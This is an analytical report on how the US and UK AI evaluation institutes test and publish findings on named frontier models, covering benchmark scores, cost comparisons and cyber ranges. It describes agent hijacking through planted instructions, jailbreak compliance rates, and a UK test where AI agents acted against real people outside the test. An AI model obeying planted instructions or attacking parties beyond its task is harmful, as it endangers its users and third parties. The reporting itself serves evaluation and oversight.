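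The center published results like this under its own name in 2024. Scale published this one, so it isn't a named-model report by the center. Scale also does business with the companies whose models it scores, which gives it a commercial interest that a government laboratory doesn't have. Still, the results are public, and they show that the center's expertise remains partly visible.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study of how companies respond to outside testing, has the best figures on whether it matters that the public sees such findings when the developers do. Stephen Casper and three co-authors at the Harvard research centre reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and independent testers had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings and kept 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable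 model or developer, and might amount to a safety hazard by the developers' own published standards.

Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. The test was demanding because the company had to describe a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a limit on access, and say publicly which finding had prompted it. The researchers found that governments had made some use of 40 of the 211 findings in policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

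The study would count a developer that quietly fixed a flaw, even on the day it heard of it, as having made no response, so the 86% is not the share of problems that companies ignored. The UK institute's way of working encourages such quiet fixes. The study also covers only published findings, so it leaves out the far larger number that the institutes passed on privately. This uncertainty is an argument for publication, because without a public finding and a public reply, nobody outside the company and the institute can check whether a flaw is still there.

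### Access, secrecy and money

Besides the renamings, developers' consent may have influenced this record, since both institutes depend on it for early access. CAISI said in its May 2026 announcement that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, but it did not say whether the new terms restrict publication. If they do, the new mandate would be a direct cause of the center's silence about American models. However, OpenAI and Anthropic still give models to the UK institute even though it publishes unflattering results about them by name. It seems unlikely that they would flatly refuse to let their own government do the same, although they may well prefer that it didn't.

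In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an American official said it had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

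Anthropic did not give the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to certain American organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mythos 5.1 is therefore missing from the table in this period because the institute had no access to it, not because it chose to leave out results.

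Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), and the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the institute has kept it since. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nonetheless argue that the institute can no longer count on early access. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but they want it to do more work that doesn't depend on companies' goodwill, such as developing methods to verify what AI developers are doing. If the institute took this advice, it might well publish more while naming fewer models.

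Accidents have also interrupted the British work. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had, in a small number of runs, acted against real people and organisations outside the test. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. If there are fewer British cyber results from around that time, the pause would be enough to explain it without a political cause.

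The effect of secrecy is harder to judge, because organizations seldom explain why they withhold a result. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts as regular recipients of the institute's findings. The US center's tests also use staff from other parts of the government, through the TRAINS taskforce. Work done for such groups tends not to be published. But both institutes already had security agencies as partners when they published their joint reports in 2024, so these partnerships alone cannot have stopped publication.

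The two institutes' budgets differ greatly. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer put the UK institute's funding at almost six times the center's, with more than three times the staff. Both ratios probably rest on the same British figure, the £66 million (roughly $87 million) a year that AISI gives on its website. The Associated Press counted only the center's regular $10 million, while Transformer added half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, for a total of $15 million.

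Congress may narrow the difference slightly. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules currently allow. An earlier draft of the broader Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million, but that bill had not been introduced when Transformer described it. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

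Every report the center has published since the renaming has been about a Chinese model. A small staff and a tight budget could explain why the reports are fewer and shorter, but not why they cover only Chinese models. The center had the resources to complete more than 40 evaluations and to write up several Chinese models at length.

Turnover among the center's directors could matter more than its budget, because someone senior has to approve a report on a powerful American company and defend it afterwards. In April 2026 the White House removed the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the center had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

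## US benchmark reports on Chinese models

Since its renaming, the US center has published at least four reports of its own on AI models, all about Chinese open-weight models. They cover three DeepSeek models (30 September 2025), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (12 December 2025), DeepSeek V4 Pro (1 May 2026) and Beijing-based Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (17 July 2026). Counting the GLM-5.2 report, the two institutes have published at least 13 reports on named models. In each of the four reports, the center found that the Chinese models were behind the best American ones. Its cost findings in 2026 were the opposite of those in 2025, and its security findings on GLM-5.2 were much milder than those on DeepSeek. The center has included no censorship results in these reports since December 2025, although censorship and party talking points were the only subjects the AI Action Plan had directed it to publish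 on.

### Three DeepSeek models, September 2025

The center compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (a later version of R1) and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Like the DeepSeek models, gpt-oss is open-weight. The center used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and others were private tests it had built with universities and federal agencies.

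NIST wrote in its announcement that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and cyber. The center listed many of the individual scores in its December report. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix reported faults in real programs, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, which is 22% more tasks but a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap was much wider on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the best American score was 90.2% and V3.1 scored 89%.

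These scores support NIST's claim about the best American model, but they don't show that American models in general were better. V3.1 scored higher than gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the December list and lower on the two cyber benchmarks. It also scored higher than Opus 4 on three of the eight. The comparison with gpt-oss matters most to a company that wants to run a model on its own machines, because it can't download GPT-5 or Opus 4.

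The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, which it defines as making an agent abandon its user's task and do harm by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Agents running on R1-0528, which NIST called DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In another test, which used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

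The 94% and 8% figures are more informative than the hijacking result, which NIST's announcement gave only as a ratio. A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1%, or 96% against 8%, and a company deciding whether to use an agent would treat those cases very differently.

Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the center ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, not through the developer's online service. Hosted services often add filters, while a downloaded model has only the safeguards its developer trained into it. The 94% figure therefore probably applies to R1-0528 when a company hosts it itself, and may not apply to DeepSeek's own app. This is the right test for American firms that download the model. It is less useful for judging how carefully each developer trained its model, because filters may have helped some of the American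 models.

NIST reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were fairly low. Ticong gives 5% for DeepSeek's V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models, so the gap in English was closer to double than fourfold.

The center also compared the cost of using V3.1 and GPT-5-mini, which it matched by performance rather than size, according to iHLS, a security news site. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average across the 13 performance benchmarks. NIST introduced this finding with the words "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", a general claim based on a comparison with one American model.

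### Lutnick's claims about DeepSeek

NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick near the top of the same announcement. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that DeepSeek's weakness shows why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". He also wrote on X that DeepSeek lags far behind "especially in cyber", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*.

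The remark about cyber fits the measurements, but the rest overstates them. "Dominates" is a poor description when DeepSeek's best model beat OpenAI's open-weight model on most of the listed tests. The center had also tested only three models from one company, which is no basis for a verdict on Chinese AI, let alone all foreign AI. The report itself was more careful. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that the report made no claim of general superiority and acknowledged "methodological limitations".

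Tom's Hardware also overstated the results. It reported in its headline that the American models won "across 19 different benchmarks", while NIST had claimed they won on "almost every" one.

Eric Hartford, who develops open models, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. His essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek* points out that NIST's report contains no evidence of backdoors or malicious code in DeepSeek's models, or of the models secretly sending data out. This matters because Lutnick had told the center in June to look for backdoors. A model that strangers can easily hijack is a risk to its users, but that doesn't mean its developer designed it to harm them. Hartford's argument about NIST's motives is weaker, and he presents it as his own opinion. The hijacking and jailbreak results would be a good reason for caution whatever NIST's motives were.

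None of the center's three later announcements includes a comment from Lutnick, and all three are noticeably drier.

### Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation five weeks later. CAISI called the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It compared the model with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the three DeepSeek models on eight benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, science and knowledge, and mathematics. CAISI listed no token budgets (limits on how much text a model may read and write during a task) and referred readers to its DeepSeek report for the method.

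The improvement was uneven. Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a cyber benchmark, against 36.7% for V3.1, but both scored 40% on Cybench. Kimi had the highest score of the seven models on SMT 2025, a set of 58 high-school math competition problems, but its 93.1% was less than one problem ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%.

To test censorship, the center asked questions in four languages and measured what share of the party's talking points a model's answers agreed with. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, much like R1-0528's, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. American users writing in English would therefore see little of this agreement. The center had added questions since September and warned that the new percentages are not comparable with the old ones.

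It also counted downloads. In the month after its release, Kimi had only 10% as many downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. That means gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1 did. In September NIST had reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, but that growth didn't mean that American open-weight models had lost the market.

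### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and compared it with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. The percentages below are the share of tasks solved, except on PortBench, which gives partial credit.

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 79% | 73% |
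| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 78% | 60% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | 79% | 63% | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 100% | 92% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 94% | 92% |
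| **Overall score** | | **800** | **1260** | **999** | **749** |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and by at most seven on the other six benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. PortBench, which the center built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a working program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning with puzzles that its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, does not publish in full.

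In the results DeepSeek had published, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On the center's tests, it performed closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

For tasks in which the model works as an agent, the center set a budget in "weighted tokens". Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An output token counts in full, new input counts at 23%, and all input, including text that the model rereads at each step, counts at another 2%. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads a million new ones and processes 20 million in total therefore uses 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000, or 830,000 weighted tokens. The limit was one million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. Such a limit makes the comparison fair, but it favours models that work concisely. The center thinks its budgets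 are probably one reason its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

DeepSeek did better on cost than in 2025. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The center counted only tasks that both models solved. It left out PortBench because the cost comparison method could not handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical trouble with GPT-5.4 mini.

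DeepSeek's prices help explain the range. V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens), 23% less for output, and about a fifth as much for input the service had already stored. Which model is cheaper depends a good deal on how often a task reuses the same input.

The change since 2025 shows that the earlier announcement described one pair of models at one moment. It doesn't show how far Chinese prices fell relative to American ones, because both models in the 2026 comparison were new and the center reported an average over 13 benchmarks in 2025 but a count over seven in 2026.

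### How the overall score works

The overall scores in the last row of the table come from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If many students answer many questions, a statistician can estimate from the same results how able each student is and how hard each question is. The center treated 35 AI models as the students and tasks from 16 benchmarks as the questions, including older benchmarks that it no longer ran on new models.

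The center gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If a model's capability equals the task's difficulty, then θ − δ is zero and the model succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds on a task by another's cancels δ, so the ratio depends only on the difference between the two capabilities. The method therefore assumes that a better model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

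For its charts, the center rescales θ to resemble chess Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time.

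Each of the two scores has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true multiple is probably between 11 and 18. On the same assumption, the center could not distinguish V4 Pro from GPT-5.4 mini, because their scores are 51 points apart and the combined margin of error is about 54.

The 14-fold difference in odds applies to single tasks, not whole benchmarks. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the cyber challenges and V4 Pro solved 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about five times as high. Benchmarks include tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can solve, which bring the two averages closer together.

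The center gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. V4 Pro's strong mathematics results therefore count for a fifth of its score. If the center had weighted all nine benchmarks equally, mathematics would have counted for a third, and V4 Pro would have looked better. Weighting the domains equally seems more sensible, because otherwise anyone could shift the result by adding another mathematics test.

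The assumption of a constant advantage is harder to defend, because V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one of the mathematics tests but solved less than half as many of the cyber challenges. A single score averages over such differences, so it is a poor guide for someone choosing a model for one purpose. The center said it chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well. It also ran only some of the 285 cyber challenges on V4 Pro and used the method to estimate the 32% from those.

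### How the center arrived at eight months

To estimate the lag, the center plotted each model's score against its release date and fitted one straight line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. In its July report, it defined a leading (or "frontier") model as one that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. V4 Pro is plotted at 800 points in April 2026, and the American line reaches 800 points at about August 2025, eight months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5, which V4 Pro roughly matched, that same month.

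Dividing the gap in points by the American models' monthly gain also gives a lag in months. If American models gained 460 points in those eight months, they gained about 58 a month, and an error of 28 points in V4 Pro's score would change the lag by only half a month.

The bigger uncertainty comes from fitting a straight line to American progress, which was uneven. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after GPT-5 and scored only about 200 points above V4 Pro's level. GPT-5.5 followed within about two months and scored another 261 points higher. The line can easily be off by a month or more at any one point, so the lag is better stated as "about 8 months" than to a decimal place. Other testers' estimates of the lag vary with their benchmarks and methods.

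### GLM-5.2 and the return of the security tests

CAISI finished its report on GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026 and released it nine days later, according to its summary (CAISI, 2026). *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long and discloses more about methods than the pages on Kimi and V4 Pro. The center judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. It did not state a lag in months, but GPT-5.2 was six months older than GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.6 was four months older.

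The six-month figure is not directly comparable with the eight months for V4 Pro. The center had dropped abstract reasoning from its comparison. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points in that area, and a Chinese model with the same weakness would look better without it. The May chart also covered only publicly released models, but the description of the July chart does not include that limit.

The center's July report again included tests of agent hijacking and harmful requests, which its December and May reports had left out. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than R1-0528 had. None of the publicly known attacks that the center tried against GLM-5.2 succeeded. Automated attacks needed more attempts than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones. These findings came from Lutnick's own department less than a year after his generalisation about foreign AI,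 and they are the best evidence against it.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even under a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on software without any wording that suggested a crime. A model that does well on a refusal test can therefore still help with offensive cyber work. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The center added that users who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

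The table shows how the subjects changed over the four reports.

| | DeepSeek, Sept 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Dec 2025 | V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability benchmarks** | 13 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| **Agent hijacking** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Harmful requests** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Censorship** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Cost** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Adoption** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
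| **Main result on capability** | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Slightly better than V3.1 | About 8 months behind | Similar to GPT-5.2 |

### American models as yardsticks

The four reports on Chinese models also contain a good deal of information about American ones. The July report gives scores for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general release. The center measured their capabilities with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, so the developers must have given the center special access. Mythos Preview completed 57% of the possible steps on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2.

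The center's agreements with developers evidently allow it to publish some results about American models, and it was still doing so in July 2026. But since the renaming it has not published a report devoted to an American model's weaknesses. Its reports on Chinese models use American scores as the standard to beat, which suits the American companies.

### Objections to the methods

Some critics distrusted the center's choice of tests. Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency that discussed the 2025 evaluation on its blog, argued that whoever picks the benchmarks, the weights and the American rivals shapes the result, and that outsiders cannot reproduce private tests. (It was probably wrong to add that the center had published no method for measuring censorship, since the center refers readers to a section of the 2025 report for it.)

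Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave FedScoop the usual reply, that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale makes private tests, so it has an interest in saying this, but V4 Pro did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report than on others, which fits the argument.

The dispute matters less for V4 Pro than it may seem, because only one of the three benchmarks with large gaps, PortBench, is completely closed to outsiders. PortBench carries at most a tenth of the overall weight, and the center has promised to describe it in detail. The center described CTF-Archive as public in July, and the ARC Prize Foundation can check results on its own puzzles.

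The center also said that it chose its benchmarks in advance, not by their results. Readers can't check this, but some evidence supports it, since five of the nine benchmarks came from the 2025 evaluation and eight of the nine were used again in July. One reason for doubt is that V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the five older benchmarks, and all the large gaps were on newer ones. But GPT-5.5 scored 96% or more on four of those five, which left little room to show how far ahead it was, so the center had a good reason to add harder benchmarks.

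An open-weight model can also perform poorly if the testers set it up wrongly. The center used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced two of Z.ai's scores and used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, where results were 5–10% lower without it. These checks make a serious setup error unlikely on question-and-answer tests. They are weaker evidence for the agent tasks, where the software around the model also affects the score. V4 Pro had two of its three largest gaps on agent tasks.

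The 2025 cost comparison deserves more of the criticism. An article on crypto exchange MEXC's website objected that the center had used the developers' online prices, although anyone can run DeepSeek's models on their own hardware. It also cited Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, which found that newer DeepSeek models matched the performance of earlier ones at less than half the price. If V3.1 cost 100 units and GPT-5-mini 65, a price cut of that size would bring DeepSeek below 50 and reverse the result.

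The center could answer that it had to pick a date and that running a large model oneself also costs money. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the center explained its choice of GPT-5-mini and called its findings preliminary. In May 2026 the center published a clearer rule, which excluded American models that were significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. One model is still a narrow basis for comparison, but GPT-5.4 mini was the cheapest serious American rival, so V4 Pro's lower cost on most benchmarks can't be the result of an easy comparison.

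### Use in Congress and the missing censorship tests

Members of Congress from both parties have used the reports. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the DeepSeek evaluations in a June 2026 letter to two White House officials. Budd (2026) wrote that the published security findings help researchers and businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" and asked the administration to let the center continue publishing.

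In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited NIST in a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In their foreword the chairmen wrote that NIST had identified a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) as the most cyber-capable open-weight model "released to date". CAISI had published a more limited finding, that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most cyber-capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June. In July the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2. The chairmen either overstated the GLM-5.2 finding or relied on a later assessment of a newer Zhipu model.

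Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August 2026 that the center had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). He asked whether it would test future models for either. His complaint was accurate, since neither the V4 Pro report nor the GLM-5.2 report has a censorship section.

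Khanna called the omission a "refusal to publish", which assumes that the center had results to withhold. The center may instead have stopped running the test, perhaps because the Kimi results showed little censorship in languages other than Chinese, or because a small staff preferred to spend its time on cyber. The White House's reported order in June to stop publishing can't be the original cause, because the test was already missing on 1 May. The Action Plan's phrase "as appropriate" also allows the omission.

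The omission weakens the official account that the reports were written because of the plan. The two 2026 reports fit Lutnick's wider task of assessing adversaries' AI better than they fit the plan.

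## UK cyber tests of named American models

While the US center was comparing Chinese models with American ones, the UK institute was publishing reports on the American models themselves. Its first after being renamed seems to be *Investigating models for misalignment*, a report on three Claude models published on 26 November 2025, a little over nine months after the name change. Earlier, in spring 2025, AISI released RepliBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can copy itself to other machines. The summary names no models, though the full study may give scores for named ones. The institute published its first report on an American model's hacking ability in April 2026, and most of its results for named models since then have been about cyberattacks.

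### From technical reports to short posts

That April report, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, is a single web page covering one model and one subject, with older models in its charts for comparison. The 2024 joint reports were far longer and covered three or four subjects each. The April report has three charts and little on method, and it refers readers to a separate paper for details of the main test. It contains nothing on biology or on how well Anthropic's safeguards held up.

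The short format did little to speed up publication. The full o1 report had taken 13 days, and the Mythos post came out up to 13 days after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. The institute does not always keep to the short format, and it published technical reports alongside its findings of August and December 2026.

The intended readers seem to have changed more than the speed. The UK institute ends its April post by advising organisations on security updates and access controls and referring them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. On 15 April Liz Kendall, a cabinet minister, cited the institute's work on Mythos in an open letter to business leaders, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. The caveats also changed, since the institutes warned readers in 2024 not to conclude that a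 model was safe, while the UK institute warned them in April 2026 not to conclude that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network.

### The Last Ones

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Such challenges usually test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion takes many such steps, in the right order and on many machines. To test whether models can do this, the institute built a cyber range, or simulated network, called "The Last Ones".

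AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the range as an imitation company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. Testers count the steps completed, so an unfinished run still gets a score.

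The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It gives the model up to 100 million tokens per run, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Scores were still rising when the models reached that limit, so a higher limit would probably produce higher scores.

The simulated network, though, has no security staff or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. After a failed attempt, a model can try something else until its tokens run out. On a defended network, the first clumsy attempt might end the attack. The institute therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems that someone had already given it access to.

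The institute began working on ranges like this before "security" was added to its name, though the new name may have helped the work along. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk dated five days before the renaming, Ghanem (2025) described how the institute was moving from public hacking challenges to realistic networks of its own.

### What ten attempts can distinguish

In the April results, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. The intervals below are calculated from the institute's counts.

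| Reported | Model | Finished The Last Ones | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

If a model's true success rate is p and its runs are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in n runs is

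C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Suppose a model finishes 3 runs in 10. If its true rate were below 7%, it would finish three or more runs less than 2.5% of the time. If the rate were above 65%, it would finish three or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result.

These intervals are too wide to rank the three successful entries. If the newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5 were equally good and finished nine of their 20 runs between them, a split at least as uneven as six and three would occur about 37% of the time. The same is true of the two versions of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts per model clearly separate only one pair in the table, the newer checkpoint and Opus 4.6, for which the corresponding probability is about 1%.

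The institute would need about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 60% and 30%. At Opus 4.6's price, that would cost around $3,400 per model, a small amount compared with the institute's budget. Time is more likely to be the obstacle, since Ghanem said the institute often has only a short window with a model before release.

The average number of steps uses more of the data but is also inconclusive. Mythos Preview's ten runs add up to about 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's 16, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three complete runs. These figures also imply a standard deviation of at least seven steps between its runs. If Opus 4.6's runs varied as much, the six-step gap between the averages would be just under two standard errors,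 which is borderline for statistical significance.

AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can be notably more capable. Results from another range, "Cooling Tower", also supported this. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The April failure revealed little about the model's ability to attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Together, the results from the two ranges make AISI's conclusion plausible, though neither is strong alone.

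The exact success rate may not matter much to a defender, because an attacker who can keep trying against an undefended network needs only one success. At a true rate of 30%, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success, and even at 7% the chance is about half. The imprecision matters more for claims about particular companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. The first point fits the British results, which are too imprecise to tell the two models apart. The second is weaker, since the lack of a catastrophe could also be due to safeguards, good defences or a shortage of attackers willing to try.

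### A range with no planted route

The Last Ones soon became too easy. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were nearly completing it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The institute's shorter tasks had become too easy earlier. In May, the institute reported that Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

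Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Unlike The Last Ones, whose designers planted weaknesses for the model to find, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route. It also runs automated protective software. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

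On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and a technical fault cut short a twelfth (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Although the samples are small, 12 successes out of 12 put the true success rate above about 74%, and even three failures by GPT-5.6 Sol would have been enough to rule out chance as a serious explanation for the difference.

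The newer model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These costs come from a test without safeguards, so they don't show what a criminal would pay to get the same work from the public version.

The institute lists many caveats, some of them serious. A configuration error put the models further inside the network than the designers intended. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. No security team, human or AI, was watching or responding. These faults make it hard to say how much more difficult Zero Energy was than a well-run company's network, though it was plainly harder than The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is good evidence of that, because the model had nearly completed the older range.

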